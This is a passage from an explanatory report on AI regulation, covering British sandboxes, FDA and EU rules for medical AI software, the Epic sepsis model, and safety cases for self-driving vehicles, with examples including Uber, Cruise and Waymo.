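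In an interview on 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of the most advanced models. He argued that the United States and China develop most of these models, so a British law would have limited effect and might cut the country off from them (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026; Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). This position is compatible with the October proposal, because a power to inspect companies doesn't oblige them to have every model tested. But protection would then depend on whether ministers chose to use the power. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had listed missing statutory powers among the gaps in British regulation.

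The government's promised Regulating for Growth Bill would relax rules instead. Ministers could suspend or change a law for a limited time so that approved companies could test a product on the market. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) explains the procedure. The government first identifies a law that blocks a new product and creates a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which that law is relaxed. Companies apply, agree on safeguards, test their products and supply evidence. If the government judges the results safe and effective, it can propose making the change permanent. One planned sandbox, the AI Growth Lab, would bring several regulators together to test AI products.

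The government calls the conditions for these trials "carefully managed criteria". It promises time limits, oversight and the ability to stop a trial if risks emerge, but its guidance does not list any laws that a sandbox is barred from relaxing. In March 2026, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked whether safety duties would be on such a list. Baroness Lloyd replied that the AI Growth Lab would have built-in safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

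A successful trial may also prove less than it seems to. If delivery robots make 30,000 trips without injuring anyone, their injury rate could still be about 1 in 10,000 trips. At that rate, they would injure about 1,000 people a year if the government then changed the law and they made 10 million trips annually. A sandbox can show that a product works and reveal common problems, but the government would need a much larger trial, or continued monitoring after the law changed, to detect rarer ones. In September, HM Treasury promised in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027, and named delivery robots as a possible use.

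### Money, skills and powers

Leaving AI to existing regulators depends on what those regulators can do. In 2024 the government gave them £10 million to prepare for AI and asked key regulators to publish their plans, including an account of their current skills. Split equally among the ten regulators in Bird & Bird's survey, the money would have come to £1 million each, enough to employ ten specialists at £100,000 for one year. Some regulators already had technical staff, such as the Competition and Markets Authority with its 80-person data and technology unit, but Bird & Bird found that others lacked the resources and expertise to deal with AI in a meaningful way.

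Critics disagree about the remedy. The academic paper *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* argues that the British approach has strengths but that regulators need more powers, more capacity and better coordination. In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) call for smaller but more capable regulators, and for the government to stop the total cost of regulation from rising. They cite survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. A risk management file could be a heavy burden for a company with five staff, even if its product is fairly safe.

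The government's current priority is economic growth. Its bill would make regulators give growth more weight without undermining core objectives such as safety, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In November 2026 the government also restored a central office, the Better Regulation Executive, to oversee a 25% cut in the administrative burden of regulation, and the government expects the cut to save £5.6 billion a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026).

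Kingman and Vadera define administrative costs as the costs of demonstrating compliance. Under management-based regulation, that demonstration is often the regulator's main evidence. If the PRA dropped the yearly self-assessment, banks would save work, but the PRA would have no document to request when it suspected a problem. The government could make some of the cut safely by removing forms that make firms provide the same information twice. If it also cuts records that only one regulator uses, that regulator will need more inspectors to gather the same information.

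## How are the risks of medical AI managed?

Medical regulators classify software by the harm it could do, and require more evidence before sale for the higher-risk classes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed nearly all AI devices now on the American market because it judged them similar to an earlier device, a route that often requires no trial on patients. The FDA also approves some updates before the company has built them. Manufacturers are still responsible for the risk management process itself, usually under ISO 14971.

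### Classes of medical software

Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent or treat disease. A program that only books appointments is not one. A device's risk class determines who checks it before sale and what its maker must show.

| | Lowest risk | Middle | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Class I: usually no FDA review | Class II: usually a comparison with an earlier device | Class III: evidence, usually clinical, that the device itself is safe and effective |
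| European Union | Class I: the maker's own declaration | Classes IIa and IIb: a notified body audits the maker and samples its files | Class III: a notified body examines each device, usually with data from a clinical investigation |
| Great Britain | Class I: the maker's own declaration | Classes IIa and IIb: an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, does the checks | Class III: an approved body examines each device |

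Under an EU rule specific to software, a program that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa, but moves to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health and to III if it could kill. The X-ray tool in the earlier example would be in at least IIb. British device law comes from older European directives that had no such rule, so much software could enter Class I, where nobody outside the company checks it before sale.

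Every device in the EU needs a clinical evaluation, but that doesn't always require a clinical trial. The maker of a Class IIa program can often rely on published studies, data from an equivalent device or tests on stored patient records.

### Clearance by similarity

The usual American route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. The company picks a device already on the market, the predicate, and shows that its own has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. Technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The maker of the X-ray tool might name an older triage program as the predicate, run its own program on stored scans that radiologists have already read, and report how many of the urgent ones it flagged.

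Such a test can measure accuracy well, but it can't show whether doctors act on the flags or whether patients get treatment sooner. To find out, the company would have to follow patients while hospitals used the tool. The 510(k) route does not require such testing (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*).

The rationale for this route is that a near-copy of a proven device doesn't need to be fully tested again. This reasoning suits a syringe better than a model that learns from examples, because two X-ray programs with the same purpose and design can be trained on different data and so miss disease in different patients. The predicate (the earlier device being copied) may also have reached the market by comparison with something older, which leaves the newest device several steps removed from any clinical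 trial.

When no suitable predicate exists, a company with a low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route. The FDA creates a new device type and can attach "special controls", which later devices of that type must also meet. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

### Approving an update before it exists

A company normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is impractical for a model that its maker often retrains. The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025. Using a plan is optional. It works as follows:

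1. **The company describes the planned changes.** It lists each one specifically. The FDA recommends including only a "limited number", as the FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes.
2. **It sets the method and the tests.** For every change, the plan covers data, retraining, performance tests and release, with pass marks fixed beforehand. Test data must be independent of training data and should generally come from different sites.
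3. **It assesses the effect.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together, and explains how the tests limit the risks.
4. **The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.**
5. **The company checks each finished update against the plan.** If the plan lists the change, and the company followed the method and met the pass marks, it documents the update and releases it. Otherwise it goes back to the ordinary rules, which usually means a new submission, as officials explained in a webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

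Suppose the maker of the X-ray tool has a plan for retraining the model on images from new scanners. The figures are again invented. On the new scanner in the earlier example, the tool flagged 85% of urgent scans, short of the 88% needed to meet the company's limit on missed ones. The plan therefore includes three tests, all on images from hospitals that supplied no training data.

| Test | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt |
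|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent scans flagged, new scanner | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 88% | 564 of 600 (94%), lower end 91.8% | 546 of 600 (91%), lower end 88.4% |
| Non-urgent scans wrongly flagged, new scanner | At most 6% | 160 of 2,000 (8%) | 110 of 2,000 (5.5%) |
| Urgent scans flagged, old scanners | At least 91% | 465 of 500 (93%) | 460 of 500 (92%) |

The first retrained model catches more urgent scans, but mostly because it flags more scans of every kind. At the hospital in the example, its 8% false alarm rate would mean 792 false alarms a year. The company can't release this version under the plan, so it retrains the model with additional healthy scans from the new machine. The second version passes all three tests.

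The second attempt should use new images. If the company tested ten versions on the same 600 scans, one might pass by luck, so a good plan also limits how often it can reuse its test data.

The impact assessment would have covered the risk that a model improves on the new scanner but gets worse on the old ones, which is the reason for the third test. It might also cover the risk that the number of flags could change suddenly, and commit the company to warning hospitals and keeping the old version ready. The company then records the results and releases the update without asking the FDA again. The company would have to follow the ordinary rules if it wanted to offer the tool for children, which the plan doesn't mention, or if it had raised the 6% limit to 8% after seeing the first result.

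A change control plan combines required management with a performance standard that the company proposes and the regulator can reject. This protects the public more than the draft European standard, under which providers set their own limits. But the FDA approves the tests before anyone knows the results, and the company then runs them and decides whether it has passed, so the protection depends largely on whether the company can be trusted. Lawyers at the FDA Law Blog wondered whether the agency would refuse plans from companies where inspections had found poor control over design changes, which would be sensible.

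If a company uses a device with an update plan as the predicate for a new device, Congress also requires it to compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated later under the plan. Otherwise, the company could base its comparison on a version that no regulator had seen.

### Rules still in draft

The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices covers design, testing, release and maintenance, and what to include in a submission. The agency published a draft in January 2025 but had not finalized it by October 2026. Finalizing it rose from second priority in fiscal year 2026 to top priority in 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Until the FDA finalizes it, companies have final guidance on planning updates but only a draft for the rest of a device's life.

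Regulation of generative AI in medical devices is less developed. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices, and draft formal guidance is among its priorities for the coming year. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported that idea but wanted it refined (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

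In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices begin in August 2028. Until then, makers follow medical device law. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices out of the Act's main regime, much as the 2026 amendment did for machinery. That would spare makers some duplicate work, but patients' protection would depend on how fully the AI requirements were carried over into device law.

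### Britain's AI Airlock

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. Companies test their products with the regulator's advice, and the MHRA learns where current rules don't fit. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes four case studies from the pilot, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025. One product answered clinicians' questions with a language model that drew on verified medical sources and gave no answer if it found too little information. The MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* records that another company, whose product predicted risks for patients with chronic lung disease, withdrew from the pilot.

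A second phase, which ended in March 2026, covered seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes (MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026)). It found that products built on language models can go beyond their intended purpose if nothing restrains them. For example, a note-taking program that began to suggest diagnoses would be doing a riskier job than the one its maker had assessed. The second phase also identified a need for adequate human oversight and for pass marks in change control plans that reflect clinical needs. The 88% mark in the X-ray example reflects clinical needs because it is based on the number of patients left waiting.

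The tests are weak evidence that any of these products is safe. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies did all the testing and analysis, although the MHRA helped to choose the questions and advised on methods. The pilot report is not formal guidance, and the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) calls its results only a snapshot. The Airlock is more useful for finding gaps in the rules, and the MHRA has passed its findings to a national commission that advises it on regulating AI in healthcare.

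### The sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Epic Systems, which sells patient record software, released a model in 2018 that gave hospital patients a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on their own records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

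The evaluation of the sepsis model covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis. Doctors had often already noticed the cases it caught, and it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

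Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains much of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical use.

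Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The Michigan result came from a single health system, but later work supported it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled figure of 0.65 from three studies, with large differences between hospitals.

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new model scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and this time Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were close to the outside results. False alarms remained common. When the researchers set the model to catch 60% of sepsis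 cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

The alert score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. A better version protects only the patients whose hospitals install it, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

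The sepsis case shows that a developer can test its model honestly and still measure the wrong thing. An outside team found the problem using its own data about three years after the model's release, and no regulator had required that test. The case is little evidence of how well FDA review works, because Epic sold the original model without FDA clearance. American law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a medical device.

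### Recalls and missing validation

Lee and colleagues matched 950 FDA-reviewed AI devices to the agency's recall records in November 2024 and found that 60 devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research found for 510(k) devices in general.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.7. For example, if companies recalled 4% of validated devices, they would recall about 10% of the others. The comparison adjusted for the device's medical specialty, its year of clearance and whether its maker was publicly traded.

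But the study does not show that more validation would have prevented the recalls. Companies that run clinical studies may be more careful in other ways. Lee and colleagues relied on public FDA summaries, which may have left out tests that some companies did. Recalls are also an uncertain measure of danger, because a company that monitors its product closely may find more faults and issue more recalls than one that doesn't. That might partly explain why publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices, had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that investors push these companies to launch quickly.

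The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, reached a similar result with 903 devices. Many of these were probably also in the first study, so the similar result supports the accuracy of the first team's analysis more than it supports the claim that validation prevents recalls.

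Lee and colleagues propose either requiring tests on patients before clearance or issuing clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances seem better suited to lower-risk software, because hospitals could use a promising tool while the company collected evidence. They would work only if the FDA withdrew devices whose makers missed the deadline.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

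The strongest of these studies is a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancer (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

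Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not come with a higher rate of false alarms.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI was no worse on this measure.

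By these figures, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Some of the roughly 80 extra cancers may have been dangerous ones that radiologists caught early, and others may have grown too slowly to ever harm the woman. Eleven fewer interval cancers isn't enough evidence to tell how many were of each kind, so the trial has shown better detection but not yet fewer deaths.

The trial shows that a company's software can be tested rigorously in ordinary clinical use. It does not show that regulation produced the benefit, since neither the 510(k) route nor EU device law normally requires such a trial for this kind of software. The trial also tested only one product, Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Results could differ with another program, or in a country where one radiologist normally reads each scan.

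These results appeared nearly five years after the first woman enrolled. If regulators demanded a new trial for every update, hospitals would have to keep using old software. A regulator could instead require a trial of the first version and use a change control plan for routine retraining. It would still need new clinical evidence when an update changed how doctors work, for example by letting the software clear some scans without a radiologist, because tests on stored images can't measure what doctors will miss once they stop reading those scans.

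## How are the risks of self-driving vehicles managed?

The company that develops a self-driving vehicle does most of the risk management. Newer rules also require it to explain why it believes the vehicle is safe, in a document called a safety case. A United Nations regulation due to take effect in January 2027 requires a public authority to review that document before approving the vehicle. Britain plans to add its own check. In the United States, no federal authority has to approve the driving software, and the regulator relies on crash reports and recalls.

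### Where the vehicle may drive itself

A self-driving vehicle is meant to drive itself only under stated conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. These can include the area, the type of road, the top speed, the weather and the time of day. For example, a driverless taxi might operate day and night on the mapped streets of one city at up to 50 km/h, but not in snow, fog or heavy rain.

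One of the strongest controls a company has is to limit a vehicle's domain, meaning the places and conditions in which it is allowed to drive. For example, keeping a taxi off the road when it snows removes the risk of it skidding on snow. But the weather can change during a trip, so the vehicle must also detect when it is about to leave its domain and stop somewhere safe.

The roads and conditions in which a self-driving vehicle operates also affect any comparison with human drivers. A self-driving taxi that doesn't operate in snow should crash less often than people who drive in all weather, even if it drives no better than they do. A fair comparison uses crashes by human drivers on the same streets in the same conditions.

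### A safety case for pedestrians at night

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims, the arguments that connect them, and supporting evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft UN rules use safety cases instead of a single pass mark for performance.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the taxi company claims its cars avoid pedestrians at night at least as well as a careful and competent driver would. It can't test this directly before release, so it divides the claim into four smaller ones. At 50 km/h, a car whose software takes half a second to react needs about 21 metres to stop on a dry road and 26 on a wet one, so the company wants the car to detect people at least 30 metres away.

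| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a pedestrian at least 30 m away | It detected 2,991 of 3,000 people in recordings of night drives | Seven of the nine people it missed were among only 200 in dark clothes |
| It predicts whether the person will step into the road | It was right in 9,900 of 10,000 simulated crossings | Simulated pedestrians never stumble or turn back |
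| It stops within 30 m | The longest of 200 stops on a test track, some of them wet, was 27 m | All the test cars had new tyres |
| It pulls over when rain becomes too heavy | It did so in all 50 trials | A car that failed nearly 6% of the time could still pass 50 trials in a row |

The first doubt is the most serious. The car failed to detect only 0.3% of people overall, but it missed 3.5% of those in dark clothes, about 50 times the rate for everyone else. The company could add a thermal camera or retrain the software on more people in dark clothes. If the missed people were all on unlit streets, the company could also limit the cars to lit streets until it had fixed the problem.

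The argument also has a gap, because all four smaller claims could be true and the main claim still be false. A child might step out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, too close for a car travelling at 50 km/h to stop in time. At 30 km/h the car would stop in about 9 metres on a dry road but about 11 on a wet one. The safety case therefore needs a fifth claim, that the car slows down beside parked vehicles and slows down more in the rain.

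UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, helps companies find such gaps. It requires a safety case and lists the subjects and hazards that the case should consider, but it sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no braking test. It also calls for an assessment by someone independent of the development team.

Under the standard, the company should keep checking its claims after release, with measurements called safety performance indicators. For the taxi, one indicator could be how often the car first detects a pedestrian less than 30 metres away. This can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. A European Commission paper tested similar indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of documents on vehicle rules. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from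 normal driving well, with an area under the curve of 0.88.

### Three ways to regulate

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | A national authority reviews the safety case and the company's safety management | The transport secretary must also authorise the vehicle | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards, none of which covers automated driving |
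| Required level of safety | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | The same, under draft principles | No federal level for the driving itself |
| After release | The company monitors its vehicles and reports safety events | The government can demand information and restrict or suspend the vehicle | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| Position in December 2026 | Not yet in force | Authorisation not yet possible | In use |

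The United Nations regulation on automated driving covers systems that do all the driving within the conditions they are designed for, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over. Its main requirements are a safety management system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that a Japanese official who helped lead the work said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these measures and on later monitoring than on strict pass marks.

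A UN forum approved rules for self-driving cars in June 2026, in two versions with different legal effects. Countries that apply the version under a 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). A country that votes for a rule under the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, but can decline if it explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

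The 1958 version of the rules was approved in June but is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, or at least 13, do so. The June vote was unanimous among those who took part, so the regulation will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027.

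Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally", meaning to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The authorisation must state the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes this test, which gives its operational design domain legal force. A named company remains responsible for the vehicle after authorisation.

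The Act calls for a statement of safety principles that aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on ten draft principles, proposes to set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and no higher. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

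The department also decided against a numerical safety target, such as a required percentage of crashes avoided. Early fleets in Britain will be too small to produce reliable crash figures, and the figures would arrive only after authorisation. The department proposes to judge how the car behaves instead, such as whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. This assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That may not be true, because software can drive well in every test and still make a rare mistake that no person would make. The Act's requirement for yearly reports on how authorised vehicles perform is therefore an important check on the principles.

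Companies can't use any of this yet because the transport secretary can't authorise a vehicle until the principles take effect. The government plans to put them to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). A separate permit for driverless passenger services became available in May 2026, but nobody had used it by September. London's first robotaxis were licensed as private hire vehicles, which legally need a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

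In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly concern equipment. *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes NHTSA's review of how 81 of these standards apply to unusual designs. For instance, the red warning symbol in the automatic braking standard is of little use in a car with no driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learns about problems with how self-driving vehicles drive partly through a 2021 order that requires companies to report certain crashes. It can then investigate and press for a recall, which for software usually means an update. Some states, including California, also require permits. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases, but the comment period runs until July 2027.

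### Uber, 2018: time to stop

The Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. It was travelling at about 70 km/h, so it was roughly 110 metres away from her. It needed about 37 metres to stop, by the same calculation as for the taxi.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious American crashes, explained in 2019 why an Uber self-driving car had not stopped for a woman crossing the road. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings. Once the software recognised the emergency, it waited another second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless braking. Uber also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

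The night-time mannequin test in the current US braking standard would probably have exposed some of these problems. But it only covers speeds up to 60 km/h, and a manufacturer can pass it with a system that another developer later turns off. A rule against disabling emergency braking without an equivalent replacement would have addressed them more directly.

To make a safety case, Uber would have had to explain in writing why it believed that the software could predict a pedestrian's path. Software that could do this only if the pedestrian used a crossing would have been hard to defend on a road where people cross elsewhere. Uber would also have needed evidence that the person on board would watch the road, even after it had cut the crew from two people to one. Still, the same managers who accepted these choices could have approved a weak safety case. An outside reviewer with access to the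 design would have had the best chance of objecting to the one-second delay, because road tests might not have shown that it was deliberate.

### Cruise, 2023: what the company left out

In October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres.

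Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, but a simple rule requiring it would have made this incident worse. A good safety case would have included the claim that the car locates an injured person before it moves. Engineers might not have imagined this exact sequence of events, but they could have foreseen that a person hit by a car might end up under it.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's vehicle regulator suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

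An outside check can work only if the checker gets the facts. A fixed rule is useful for disclosure because anyone can see whether a report mentions that a car dragged someone. Britain's Act makes it a crime to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information it has required. Once those provisions are in force, individuals can face up to five years in prison, including senior managers who consented to the offence and the person the company named as responsible for the information, unless that person took all reasonable precautions.

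The maximum prison sentence rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Hiding the fact that a Cruise taxi had dragged a woman would not have met this test by itself, because she was already hurt. It could have met the test if another taxi had later dragged someone else.

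### Waymo: fewer crashes, but passing school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the best published safety record of the three. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's own peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles driven without a human up to January 2025, which found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

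These comparisons are mostly with ordinary drivers, not careful ones. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, an 85% reduction against the average would still be a 70% reduction against careful drivers. However, Waymo supplied the data for both studies, and the results come from American cities. Britain's draft principles would require comparisons with unimpaired British drivers in similar places.

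Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped, then drove past. Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and filed a recall in December. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. According to Reuters's *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, while Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March.

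The incident rate could have fallen even if most incidents came after the update. Suppose there were 10 incidents in five months with 1,500 cars, then 15 in ten months with 2,500 cars. The monthly rate per car would have fallen by more than half. But the update was supposed to stop cars from passing buses, so even a reduced rate suggests that the fix was incomplete.

This problem came to light through the fixed traffic rule, since anyone who sees a car pass a stopped bus can tell that it broke the law. A safety case could have revealed it earlier if Waymo had been required to show, before declaring the repair finished, that the cars stayed stopped in many different encounters with buses. NHTSA's inquiry is also an outside check, but it began almost a year after the update.

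Britain's Act lets the government suspend an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, but suspending a whole fleet could do more harm than good. If robotaxis cause 15 serious crashes over a distance on which human drivers would cause 100, replacing the robotaxis with human drivers adds 85 crashes. The Act also lets the government change an authorisation, so it could instead keep the cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day. That would remove most of the danger to children while the company fixed the software.

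### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Critics of safety cases object that a company usually starts from the conclusion that its vehicle is safe. It has already built the vehicle and wants to release it, so its engineers look for supporting evidence and may explain away the rest. A British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft made a similar criticism. In the taxi example, a company could truthfully report that its cars detected 99.7% of pedestrians at night but leave out how well they detected those wearing dark clothes.

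Supporters reply that someone independent should try to prove the argument wrong, and both UL 4600 and the UN regulation provide for independent review. Such review works well against honest overconfidence, because an outsider has less reason to overlook a missing claim, such as the one about parked vans. It works less well when the company controls what the reviewer sees, as the Cruise case shows.

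The reviewer also needs something definite to check. Britain proposed guidance under which each company would explain how it had applied the "competent and careful" standard, and could choose among several methods (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). In September 2026 it also pointed out that some requirements in the UN regulation lack instructions for assessing them. Japan warned that when one AI model does everything from seeing the road to deciding how to drive, reviewers may be unable to find out why the system made a mistake, or to reproduce it. These problems matter more under mutual recognition, because one country's lenient review can open other countries' markets to the same car.

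Reviewers would depend less on the company's account if they chose some of the tests themselves. For the taxi, they could record 1,000 pedestrians in dark clothes at night and keep the recordings from the developers until the test. If the software missed about 35 of the pedestrians, as expected from its earlier results, the company would have to fix the car or narrow its domain, even if the rest of its safety case was persuasive.

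## How is robustness tested before a system is released?

Developers test robustness by changing conditions such as the images a system receives, the hospital they come from or the server the system runs on. They measure how much worse the system performs and check whether the drop is within a set limit. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but it doesn't specify which changes to test or what the limit should be, so providers choose both. A mathematical method can also prove that a system's answer will stay the same under very small changes to an input.

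### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the official text of the duty. Its five paragraphs leave most of the practical questions open.

| Paragraph | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 15(1) | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Which level is appropriate |
| 15(2) | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement | Which ones, and by when |
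| 15(3) | The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions | Which metrics to use |
| 15(4) | The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Which faults, and how severe |
| 15(5) | The system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | How skilled an attacker to assume |

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, contrasts "appropriate" in Article 15(1) with "as resilient as possible" in Article 15(4). Suppose the X-ray tool flags 92% of urgent scans, but only 88% when the images are blurred, and an expensive redesign would raise that to 90%. The provider could argue that 88% is appropriate for a tool that doctors back up, but would find it harder to argue that the tool is as resilient as possible.

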